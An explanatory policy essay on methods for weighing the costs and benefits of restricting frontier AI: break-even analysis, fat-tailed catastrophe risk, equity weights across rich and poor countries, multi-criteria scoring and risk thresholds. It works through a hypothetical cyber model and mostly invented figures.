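In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption of a new technology should usually start slowly and speed up as evidence of safety accumulates. Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage grows along with the technology's power. Companies adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. The best restrictions may also differ between industries, since a disaster would do far more damage in some than in others.

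The argument for delay assumes that people will learn about the risks while they wait. Laboratory tests can clarify some risks, but others appear only when people use the technology. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2025 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which faster adoption is generally better when people learn from adoption. For the same reason, releasing the cyber model to vetted defenders would reveal more about its dangers than withholding it from everyone.

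### The costs of delay

Delay can also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when people should build AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die and such an AI might greatly extend their lives. Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people and finds that, under many of his assumptions, they should accept a considerable risk of catastrophe. He finds that the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, although a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

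Whether delaying superintelligent AI would save lives overall depends heavily on how many deaths its promised cures would prevent. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If the cures would prevent all these deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. If they would prevent only a tenth of them, about 0.075 points would be enough. Both figures would be lower if we counted years of life instead of lives, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, and extinction would take more years from the average victim.

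Nobody has shown that AI will bring such cures, and a short restriction on one cyber model might not delay them, though restrictions on AI research in general could. An advisory body should therefore include lost medical progress in its assessment of a policy only if the policy would slow that progress, and it should explain how the policy would do so.

A developer can also do more safety research without slowing down. Gan models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, while a developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. If the developer shifts computing power from serving customers to safety research, new capabilities still arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research instead delays everything that customers would gain from the finished technology.

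The model also separates the danger that accumulates each month a capable system is in use from the danger that comes with each increase in capability, however fast that increase happens. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs exposure to the first danger and does not directly reduce the second.

In Gan's baseline, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, with the extra safety work concentrated early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. Allowing capability research to slow as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point. Both starting probabilities are assumptions, and Gan describes the results as a scenario, not as estimates of the actual danger. The comparison is still useful to an advisory body because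 it shows that the cost of a safety measure includes the value of what the computing power would otherwise have done.

### When rare disasters dominate the total

The expected loss from disasters is easy to estimate if the worst ones are rare enough. Suppose that in a given year a $10 billion disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening, a $100 billion disaster a 0.1 per cent chance and a $1 trillion disaster a 0.001 per cent chance. They add $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million to that year's expected loss. If this pattern continued, an analyst who ignored disasters larger than $1 trillion would underestimate the total only slightly.

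If disasters causing losses of $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion had chances of 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent respectively, each would add $1 billion to the expected loss. If the pattern continued, disasters of $10 trillion and $100 trillion would add another $1 billion each, and the total would depend on the largest disaster the analyst included. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a fat tail, because extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get larger.

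The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009, in work on climate change, that a fat tail can make the expected loss infinite. People with little data cannot rule out that the possible outcomes are far more spread out than those they have seen, and averaging over all the possible spreads makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be under any single best guess. In standard formulas for wellbeing, a dollar is also worth more the poorer a person is, without limit. If the chance of ruin shrinks more slowly than the harm grows as outcomes worsen, the expected loss is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has to avoid the danger.

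No government could follow that advice, and it would apply to every danger with a fat tail at once. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special assumptions about the tail and people's preferences. Any finite limit on the possible loss makes the expected loss finite. Weitzman recognised that an analysis needs a limit and related it to the value of a statistical life. For the United States, 330 million people at $10 million each would give a limit of $3.3 quadrillion.

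Weitzman's warning still matters even with a limit that high. If two experts disagree by 0.01 percentage points about the chance of extinction, their estimates of the expected loss to the United States differ by $330 billion. That is about 18 times the $18 billion difference between option B and general release in the running case, so even a disagreement this small could outweigh the ordinary costs and benefits, however carefully they are estimated. An advisory body should show expected losses with and without the most extreme outcomes, so that governments can see how much of the total depends on them.

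### Break-even analysis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider three ways to estimate such a probability. Insurers can use past accidents to estimate the chance of another, but AI has never caused an extinction. Physicists can calculate some risks from well-tested theory, but no comparable theory describes how AI would destroy humanity. The third way is personal judgement, which nobody can check properly because forecasts of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent will both look right for as long as nothing happens.

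A precise probability would give a false impression of knowledge, but a government still has to decide whether to act. If it rejects a measure because nobody knows the probability, it is still making a judgement about probability, because it acts as though the measure would prevent too little harm to justify its cost.

Break-even analysis makes this judgement explicit. Instead of estimating how much a measure reduces a risk, the analyst works out how large the reduction would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

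break-even reduction = net cost of the measure ÷ loss if the catastrophe happens.

For example, Jones thinks it would be easy to justify spending about $100 billion a year on reducing AI risk in the United States. Over ten years that would cost $1 trillion, ignoring discounting. If the catastrophe would kill every American, at a cost of $3.3 quadrillion, the programme would have to lower its probability by 0.03 percentage points to break even. If it would kill a million Americans, at a cost of $10 trillion, the programme would have to lower its probability by 10 points. Someone who doubts estimates of both probabilities can still compare these reductions with what the programme is likely to achieve.

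The research organisation RAND has used the method for AI. A RAND report from October 2025 examines "what must be true" for measures against AI risks to be worth their costs, according to RAND's topic page *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*. A 2026 study uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major US investment in research to make AI trustworthy, safe and secure could be justified under various plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs, as summarised in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). The method suits research funding particularly well because nobody can know in advance what the research will discover.

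A measure that also prevents lesser accidents can break even with a smaller reduction in catastrophic risk. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that debates about AI concentrate on extinction and abundance and neglect the many futures in between. Frequent accidents that each cost millions or billions of dollars could cancel much of the benefit from AI without a single catastrophe. Suppose that backup systems for hospitals cost $10 billion and prevent $8 billion of ordinary losses. Preventing catastrophes then has to provide only the remaining $2 billion of benefit, so the break-even reduction in risk is one fifth of what it would otherwise be.

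Break-even analysis only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The analyst no longer needs an exact probability, but someone must still judge whether the actual reduction in risk is above or below the break-even level. This is easy when nearly all plausible estimates fall on one side of that level, but when they fall on both sides, the disagreement remains and the advisory body needs a rule for deciding under it. The analysis also requires an estimate of the catastrophe's size, which can be just as speculative as the probability.

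### Break-even figures for the running case

Suppose, again with invented figures, that criminals could use the hypothetical cyber model to shut down power and payment systems across several countries for weeks. The catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, made up of $3 trillion in lost output and repairs and $2 trillion for 200,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. The $2 trillion would change if the body used a different value of life for each country.

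Compared with general release (option A), restricting the model has these net costs before anyone counts the catastrophe:

| Restriction | Benefits lost | Ordinary damage avoided | Net cost | Break-even cut in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: defenders only, 6 months | $36 billion | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.36 points |
| C: no access, 6 months | $60 billion | $24 billion | $36 billion | 0.72 points |
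| C with rivals joining in, 18 months | $180 billion | $72 billion | $108 billion | 2.16 points |

Option B is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of a catastrophe by more than 0.36 percentage points ($18 billion ÷ $5 trillion), or about one case in 280. The coordinated hold needs a cut six times as large, because it lasts three times as long and has twice the net cost per month.

To be the best choice, C must pass its own test and also be better than B. C costs $18 billion more than B, so it must lower the probability of catastrophe by a further 0.36 percentage points. Suppose B prevents 75 per cent of catastrophes, the same share as for ordinary damage, and C prevents all of them. B is then better than general release if general release would add more than 0.48 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe over the six months. C is better than B only if general release would add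 more than 1.44 points. Between those two figures, B (release to defenders) is the best of the three options.

An advisory body could ask its experts which of these ranges they find plausible, without asking them to agree on a number, but they might still disagree. In the biosecurity survey, the middle half of the forecasts for a different kind of disaster ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. A similar spread here would include the ranges for both general release and option B.

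The thresholds also depend on the accuracy of the other inputs. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion instead of $5 trillion, B would need a cut of 1.8 points. The earlier range for the value of general access, $5 billion to $15 billion a month, puts B's net cost between zero and $36 billion. B's threshold could therefore be from zero to 0.72 points, even if everyone agreed on the $5 trillion figure.

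The body must also count only the catastrophes that a restriction prevents, not those it postpones. Attackers will get the capability anyway when the rival releases its model in month six. If defenders use the delay to repair power and payment systems, it will permanently prevent some attacks. But under option C, defenders have only their existing tools for those repairs, so an attack that C blocks in month three may happen in month nine instead.

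## Counting gains and losses across countries

The catastrophe in the running case kills 200,000 people in several countries, and the break-even figures value each death at $10 million. A body that used each country's own value of a statistical life would get a lower total. Suppose 150,000 of the victims live in poorer countries, where the value is $1 million. The same 200,000 deaths would cost $650 billion instead of $2 trillion, and the whole catastrophe would cost $3.65 trillion instead of $5 trillion. Option B, release to vetted defenders first, would then have to cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.49 percentage points instead of 0.36 to break even.

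The dollar values placed on reducing the risk of death differ across countries because people can only offer money they have. Someone who earns $2,000 a year can't give up $1,000 for a slightly lower risk of death. National regulators mostly avoid this problem by using one figure for all their citizens. Nobody sets such a figure for the world, so a global sum in dollars gives less weight to harm to poor people, whether they lose their lives, a harvest or their savings.

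### The climate dispute of 1995

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) met this problem while preparing its second major report, which included a chapter estimating the social costs of climate change. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported that the chapter valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. The dispute was not simply between economists from rich countries and everyone else, since the chapter's authors included both David Pearce of University College London and R. K. Pachauri of India's Tata Energy Research Institute.

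India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva in late July 1995, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors, according to India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995). Delegates vetoed the chapter's summary and called for a common value of life, preferably the higher one.

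David Pearce refused to revise the chapter. He said that a common value might be legitimate but was not what the IPCC had asked for, that averaging the values would hardly change the overall conclusions, and that there was no scientific basis for applying the highest value to everyone. An invented example shows why the choice of common value matters so much. Suppose climate change kills 100 people in rich countries and 900 in poor ones:

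| Value of a life | Total loss | Share of the loss in poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $240 million | 38% |
| The average, $240,000, for everyone | $240 million | 90% |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $1.5 billion | 90% |

Averaging leaves the total unchanged, as David Pearce argued, but the value the delegates preferred makes the total about six times as large. That increase could have reversed the chapter's apparent message. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a pressure group, claimed that the work put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 per cent of world output and the cost of preventing it at more than 2 per cent, so governments would conclude that it was cheaper to do little. Pearce denied this and said the chapter contained plenty to justify action.

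Meyer also pointed out that the valuations assumed poor countries would stay poor, while the IPCC's emissions forecasts assumed they would grow richer. An AI assessment would repeat the mistake if it forecast rapid growth in poor countries but valued future deaths there at today's incomes.

The governments eventually accepted a text that described the disagreement. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* states that there is no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, and that using rich countries' values everywhere would make the estimated damage several times larger. Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* (2007) claims that the authors had to redo their analysis, but the accepted summary suggests otherwise, because it warns that equal values might give different totals from the ones it reports.

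Later reports moved towards a common value. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the IPCC's 2001 report, describes applying one average value, about 1 million euros, in every country. It notes that many analysts find it unacceptable to use different values when the international community decides the policy. The IPCC (2007) later described using average incomes as a recommendation, intended to treat all human beings as equal. The moral philosopher John Broome co-wrote the chapter *Social, Economic and Ethical Concepts and Methods* (Kolstad, Urama and colleagues, 2014) for the IPCC's 2014 report.

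The dispute may also have discouraged comparisons of costs and benefits. Global Dashboard describes a 2007 talk in which an IPCC co-chair gave the costs of cutting emissions but not the damage this would avoid, and attributes the omission to memories of the 1995 dispute. That is one blogger's explanation, but an AI body would still do well to agree on how it values lives before anyone sees a total.

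### One value of life for everyone

A common value of a statistical life is easy to explain and treats every death alike, but its level is hard to choose. The IPCC's average of 1 million euros is far below the $11.8 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, even after adjusting for inflation, so Americans could fairly complain that it understates what they would pay for safety.

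Placing a high value on each life saved can mislead poor countries that have to pay for safety themselves. Suppose a $4 million upgrade to a hospital network prevents one death in expectation. At $10 million a life, the upgrade's benefit is two and a half times its cost. But if the health ministry could prevent 400 deaths by spending the same money on vaccines, the upgrade would be a terrible choice. This objection is weaker when a richer country pays and would not otherwise have spent the money on vaccines.

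A common value of life also leaves all other losses measured in ordinary dollars, unadjusted for income. A fraud that takes a family's $500 savings counts the same in a poor village as in a wealthy suburb, though the village family may go hungry while the suburban family takes a cheaper holiday.

### Equity weights

An equity weight corrects for this by counting a dollar gained or lost by a poor person as more than a dollar to a rich one:

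weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At η = 0, every dollar counts the same. At η = 1, losing 1 per cent of income counts the same for everyone. In the simplest economic models, η is also the coefficient of risk aversion that Jones uses to weigh growth against extinction. With a reference income of $50,000, the weights are:

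| η | Person with $50,000 | Person with $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |

A $100 loss to the poorer person therefore counts as $1,000 at η = 1 and about $3,200 at η = 1.5.

Equity weights can have the same effect as a common value of life. If people everywhere value a statistical life at 100 times their annual income, the figure is $5 million for a person who earns $50,000 and $500,000 for one who earns $5,000. At η = 1, the poorer person's weight of 10 raises the second figure to $5 million, so the two lives count equally. This is why the IPCC treats an average value as a special case of equity weights. At η = 1.5, the poorer person's life would count as about $16 million, three times the richer person's, which few people would defend. Applying weights to a value of life that is already equal would be a similar mistake.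 It is safer to give all lives the same value and apply the weights only to money.

No experiment can establish the right η for a global body. The IPCC considers a value of 1 broadly consistent with how governments redistribute income, but that evidence covers only redistribution within countries. Rich countries typically spend less than 1 per cent of their income on foreign aid, so they don't give foreigners a weight of 10. A body that used this weight would be asking governments to accept a principle they don't follow in their own budgets. But leaving the weights out is also an ethical choice, because it sets η at zero.

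The weights can also favour wasteful policies. A rule that cost people with incomes of $50,000 a total of $9 billion and gave people with incomes of $5,000 a total of $1 billion would pass at η = 1. Both groups would be better off if the richer group instead paid the poorer group $2 billion directly. Economists therefore often advise governments to choose the policy with the largest unweighted gain and to redistribute the money separately. The IPCC accepts this separation only if institutions that can redistribute the costs exist or can be created. Such institutions barely exist for AI, although the UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI.

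Analysts who apply the weights to national averages would also give a millionaire in a poor country a weight of 10 and a poor person in a rich country a weight of 1. Income data for smaller groups would reduce this problem, if the body could get them.

### Separate accounts

The body could instead report gains and losses for each group of countries and let governments add them up. Nobody would then have to agree on η, and each government could see what an option would do to its own people. But separate accounts do not rank the options when one group gains and another loses. The results also depend on how the body groups countries, since the total for a broad group can hide one country's heavy losses.

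Separate accounts also show payments between countries, which cancel out in a global sum. If a bank in Kenya pays a developer in California $1 million, Kenya's account shows a loss and the US account shows an equal gain. If a dollar in Kenya is weighted 10 times as much as a dollar in the United States, the payment alone counts as a net loss of $9 million, which the bank's benefit from the service would have to offset. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that high market concentration can allow AI firms to charge significant rents, so these payments could be large.

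### Where AI's gains and losses fall

The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. Use of AI is less concentrated, but the UN Panel finds that the global South lags far behind, and a quarter of the world's population is still offline. To benefit from AI, people with access also need skills, suitable data and institutions that can act on what the AI produces.

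An assessor can't estimate the benefit of AI in Ethiopia by multiplying the number of users there by $124.50, the monthly value the average US user places on AI. Ethiopians would name a lower sum partly because they have less money, and equity weights can correct for that. But the tools may also work less well for them, and the weights should not remove that real difference in benefit.

Language is one reason. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them. The UN Panel gives the example of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has translated smallpox as syphilis, gonorrhoea as diabetes, and a patient's intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides.

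*Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) reports the same errors in 500 English medical sentences translated into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, both spoken in Ethiopia. Native speakers graded the translations and a physician checked the grades. In both languages, over 17 per cent of the mistranslations in messages from doctors to patients could pose a high clinical risk. Rewording the English first, or translating through a related language, did not reduce the risk when the underlying translation was poor.

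The study used Google Translate, so it provides only indirect evidence about frontier language models. Nigatu and colleagues also chose sentences to capture a wide range of errors, so their error rates may not apply to ordinary use. But broader evidence supports the same concern. According to the UN Panel, even models built for dozens of languages perform well in only a few, and recent studies find that the gap is not narrowing.

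Safeguards are also uneven across countries. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and their protections may not cover local crimes, such as a scam on an East African mobile payment service. A safety test in English could therefore underestimate the harm elsewhere. Valuing that harm at local incomes would lower the estimate further in poorer countries.

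The UN's first Global Dialogue, held in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* describes calls there to give developing countries not only access to AI but also the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. A country can gain from cheap foreign models while losing control over their standards and safeguards. Separate accounts should record that loss even if nobody can price it.

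### A restriction that helps one group and hurts another

Open-weight models are an especially clear example of how countries' interests conflict. The UN Panel reports that developers in the global South have adapted them to predict crop yields and to analyse medical images where patients receive care. Sensitive data can stay in the country, and the original developer cannot cut off access. But criminals anywhere can remove the safeguards from these models.

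Suppose governments are considering whether to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. With invented figures, in billions of dollars a year, the restriction has these effects:

| Effect | Richer group ($50,000 a person) | Poorer group ($5,000 a person) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack damage avoided | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Benefits lost | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Net effect | +6.0 | −1.8 |

In ordinary dollars, the restriction has a net benefit of $4.2 billion. At η = 1, the poorer group's loss counts as $18 billion, so the restriction has a net loss of $12 billion. The result changes sign at η ≈ 0.52, so two governments could agree on every estimate in the table and still disagree about the restriction because they use different values of η.

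If the richer group paid the poorer one $3 billion a year, the richer group would end up $3 billion ahead and the poorer group $1.2 billion ahead, so the restriction would be better for both at any η. Such a deal is possible because the total in ordinary dollars is positive, but the poorer group still loses if nobody pays. Richer countries could offer cheap access to hosted models instead of money, but the poorer group would probably value this less than the weights themselves, because the host could withdraw it.

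Equity weights don't always favour openness. The UN Panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has less capacity to limit the damage. If the restriction prevented $2.5 billion of attack damage in the poorer group instead of $0.2 billion, that group would gain a net $0.5 billion. Better data on attacks in poorer countries could therefore do more to resolve the question than debating η.

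The choice of vetted defenders in the running case has a similar effect. If they all worked for companies in rich countries, they would repair widely used software but might never examine a mobile payment system in East Africa. Including a few local security teams would cost little and protect people whose losses add little to a dollar total.

### Harms that other people's gains may not offset

Even with equity weights, a large enough gain to some people can outweigh any loss to others. Critics who start from human rights reject this trade-off for certain harms. The UN Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. Image generators also entertain people and save designers money, and with enough users those gains could exceed whatever sum an economist assigned to the children's suffering. Most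 people would still find the abuse unacceptable, since the children never agreed to the risk and got nothing in return.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, offers a different method called HUDERIA, which its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted in November 2024. It is voluntary guidance for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors examine the context in which people will use the system, consult those it may affect, and judge each possible harm by its probability, scale, scope and reversibility. They then plan how to prevent or reduce the harms. They do not have to convert a harm into money or subtract it from someone else's gain.

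This is a good way to find people whom a global total would hide, but it is less useful when every option threatens somebody's rights. In the running case, releasing the cyber model to everyone exposes hospital patients to more attacks. Restricting it leaves hospitals outside the vetted group without a tool that could protect their patients.

Economists reply that refusing to put a price on a harm does not remove the need to choose. A health ministry with a fixed budget decides whom to save whether or not it puts a monetary value on lives, and without a consistent value it may save fewer people. A right never to face even a small risk of death would also rule out roads, which ambulances need to reach patients.

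The reply is most convincing when the people who bear a risk also share the benefits, as most road users do, and much less convincing for the children in the deepfakes. An advisory body could therefore consider only options that protect against that kind of abuse, and use cost-benefit analysis to compare them. If the necessary filters cost developers $50 million a year, governments would know the cost of the protection without anyone having to assign a monetary value to the abuse.

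## Combining the estimates into a recommendation

Bank regulators have already weighed the cost of a global rule against the harm from a rare disaster. The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) examines whether banks should hold more capital, the shareholder funding that absorbs losses first. The committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors from many countries, and its standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them.

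More capital makes a banking crisis less likely. It also makes loans dearer, so people invest and spend slightly less. The committee expressed both effects as a percentage of a year's economic output:

net yearly benefit = fall in the yearly probability of a crisis × cost of a crisis − output lost each year.

The assessment's central estimate of the cost of a banking crisis is 63 per cent of a year's output, the median of comparable studies. Most of that loss comes long after the panic. If output stays 3 per cent below its earlier path permanently, and later years are discounted at 5 per cent a year, the losses add up to 63 per cent. The cost of preventing crises is lower output, by about 0.09 per cent for each percentage point added to banks' capital ratios, with estimates from 0.02 to 0.35 per cent across 13 economic models.

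Raising capital from 7 to 8 per cent of banks' risk-weighted assets cuts the yearly probability of a crisis from 4.6 to 3.0 per cent. The benefit is about 1 per cent of output a year (1.6 points × 63 per cent), more than ten times the cost. Further increases help less, because banks are already further from failure. The table gives the net benefit as a percentage of yearly output:

| Capital ratio | If a crisis costs 19% of output | If it costs 63% | If it costs 158% |
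|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.71 | 4.70 |
| 13% | 0.21 | 1.96 | 5.73 |
| 15% | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5.90 |

The best ratio is 10 per cent if crises do no permanent damage, 13 per cent on the central estimate, and at least 15 per cent if the damage is large and permanent. But every figure in the table is positive. The Basel Committee therefore concluded that there was "considerable room to tighten" the rules and declined to name a level. It published the report as one input to setting the new standards. An AI body could likewise give firm advice on the direction of a policy and leave its exact strength open.

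The direction of the recommendation was also hard to overturn. A percentage point of capital costs 0.09 per cent of output, so it breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of a crisis by 0.14 percentage points. The estimated cut from the first point was 1.6 percentage points. The cost of that first point would exceed its benefit only if the highest of the 13 cost estimates were combined with the lowest cost of a crisis.

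### What AI lacks

The committee could count crises. One list has 24 in its member countries over 25 years and another has 34, or roughly one per country every 20 to 25 years. Researchers could compare countries whose banks had held different amounts of capital before those crises, and national statistics recorded what happened to output afterwards.

Even with this record, the Basel Committee found the rate at which the benefits build up "very hard to pin down". It used six models to link capital to the probability of a crisis. It also looked for evidence that capital makes crises milder, but it had data on only ten crises and found a weak relationship, so it counted that benefit as zero.

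An AI body can do a similar calculation for ordinary cybercrime, which happens every day and leaves some records, but not for an AI catastrophe, because none has happened. AI also has no equivalent of the capital ratio, a single number that many countries have measured and varied for decades. How far a rule lowers the risk was the most important input for banks, but it is the weakest for AI, because the UN Panel found little evidence that any AI governance instrument works. Mistakes can also be harder to correct, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, while a bank regulator who sets the ratio too low can raise it the next year.

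### Scoring on several criteria

Multi-criteria analysis lets a body compare options without converting everything into money. The members list what matters, score each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion, give every criterion a weight and add up the weighted scores. For the hypothetical cyber model, the invented estimates give these scores:

| Criterion | A: general release | B: defenders only, 6 months | C: no access, 6 months |
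|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to users | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Ordinary attack damage avoided | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Catastrophes avoided | 0 | 67 | 100 |

The 67 is based on the assumption that B prevents two-thirds of the catastrophes that C prevents, slightly less than the 75 per cent used in the earlier break-even calculation.

Three sets of weights, none of which looks unreasonable, produce three different winners. With equal weights, C wins with 67 points, B gets 61 and A gets 33. If benefits get half the weight and the two security criteria share the rest, B wins with 55 points, and A and C get 50 each. If benefits get 60 per cent of the weight, A wins with 60 points.

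The list of criteria can be just as decisive. Two of the three criteria concern security, so equal weights give security two-thirds of the total. If the members merged those two into one and again used equal weights, B would win instead of C. A member who wanted a restriction could argue for splitting security into more criteria, and each split would seem to make the assessment more thorough.

Weights are also easy to misunderstand. Equal weights imply that avoiding all $24 billion of ordinary damage is worth as much as keeping all $60 billion of benefits, which few people would accept if they saw the sums. Members should therefore say how much they value moving from the worst score to the best on each criterion, not how important they consider the criterion. If they answered in dollars, the method would reproduce a cost-benefit analysis. Scoring is more useful for effects that nobody can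 price, such as a country's loss of control over the AI systems it depends on. Even then, members should fix the weights before they see the scores, and publish the range of weights over which their preferred option ranks first.

Panels that write guidelines for the World Health Organization use evidence-to-decision tables, which list several criteria without combining them arithmetically. A panel considers how large a treatment's good and bad effects are, how certain the evidence is, how patients value the outcomes, what the treatment costs, how it affects health inequality, and whether people will accept it and clinics can provide it. The panel records each judgement in the table beside the evidence for it, then makes a recommendation and labels it strong or conditional.

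A table like this suits a global body because a government can disagree with one row and still use the rest. A country with few security specialists might accept every estimate for option B but doubt that it could get any of its own organisations into the vetted group. However, the panel still has to weigh the rows against one another, so two panels could fill in identical tables and give opposite advice. Outsiders cannot check this weighing because it happens in discussion.

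The World Internet Conference report also avoids weights. It sorts AI risks by urgency and possible consequences, without numerical limits, and assigns a response to each of the four combinations. For example, the response to urgent but localised harm is rapid containment, while the response to urgent harm that could be widespread and hard to reverse is assessment before deployment and perhaps postponement. The cyber model would probably fall into the second group. But both criteria describe harm, so the scheme cannot be used to judge whether postponement is worth the benefits users would lose.

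### Limits instead of balancing

A body can also set a limit on risk and rule out any option that exceeds it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of limit:

- A compute threshold concerns the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.
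- A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, such as breaking into a defended network without help.
- A risk threshold concerns the probability and size of harm. For example, a release must not raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would derive them from risk thresholds. Regulators or companies would decide how much risk is acceptable, build a risk model to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that limit, and trigger safeguards at that level. Testers would then only have to measure capability, which is easier than estimating risk. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them until risk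 estimates become more reliable. This seems right, given that the upper end of Murray and colleagues' ransomware estimates was about 200 times the lower end.

The strongest argument for any threshold is that people set it before they know what they will have to give up to meet it. A company that has just paid to train a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable. Stating the limit in expected deaths also helps to allocate safety spending sensibly, because the same limit can apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons. However, a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step of an attack, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the total.

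The risk limits that could be copied from other industries differ enormously. US aviation rules require a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under a British limit on transporting dangerous substances. Under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, the threshold is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

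The type of risk limit matters as much as its level. Suppose general release of the cyber model added 1.5 percentage points to the chance of the catastrophe, which would kill 200,000 of the 500 million people in the affected countries. The average person's risk of death would rise by 6 in a million. British nuclear regulators consider a risk to a member of the public unacceptable only above 100 in a million per plant-year, so the release would pass a similar limit on individual risk. It would fail a limit like the British one on large accidents, because the added chance of catastrophe is 150 times that limit, even though that limit is for an accident that kills 1,000 people.

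Many regulators set two limits on risk. Between them, a company must keep reducing the risk until further cuts would cost "grossly" more than they are worth. Costs count for less here than in a cost-benefit analysis, where the company could stop as soon as costs exceeded benefits. For the very worst outcomes, this test has the same problem as Weitzman's infinite expected loss. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity appear infinite, so no safety measure could cost too much.

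According to Touzet and colleagues, the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors all combine probability estimates with absolute guarantees against certain events. An engineer can show, for example, that a reactor will shut down under specified conditions. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because a model's inner workings are learned from data rather than designed piece by piece. An AI threshold therefore rests almost entirely on estimates and tests.

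### Who sets the limit, and on what

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it commit to specify criteria for accepting systemic risks and to use them to decide whether to proceed with a model, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable, relate to capabilities and be set in advance. A company should release a model only when all its systemic risks are acceptable.

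Each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk. Two signatories with equally dangerous models could make opposite decisions and both comply with the code. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, since the public bears much of the risk. An advisory body could help by publishing a common scale, so that governments could see how much risk each company's criteria allow. It would also have to set a single baseline, because *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers measure added risk against different baselines.

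Some limits are hard to translate into risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that its system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. If every attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would probably get an answer. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many people would try and what they could do with the answer.

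Thresholds also fail to cover harms that nobody included in them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises company frameworks for concentrating on the misuse of advanced capabilities and neglecting slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination or the decline of democratic norms. Limits on individual models also leave the total risk from all models together uncapped, as does judging each release by its marginal risk.

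### Should benefits excuse a breach?

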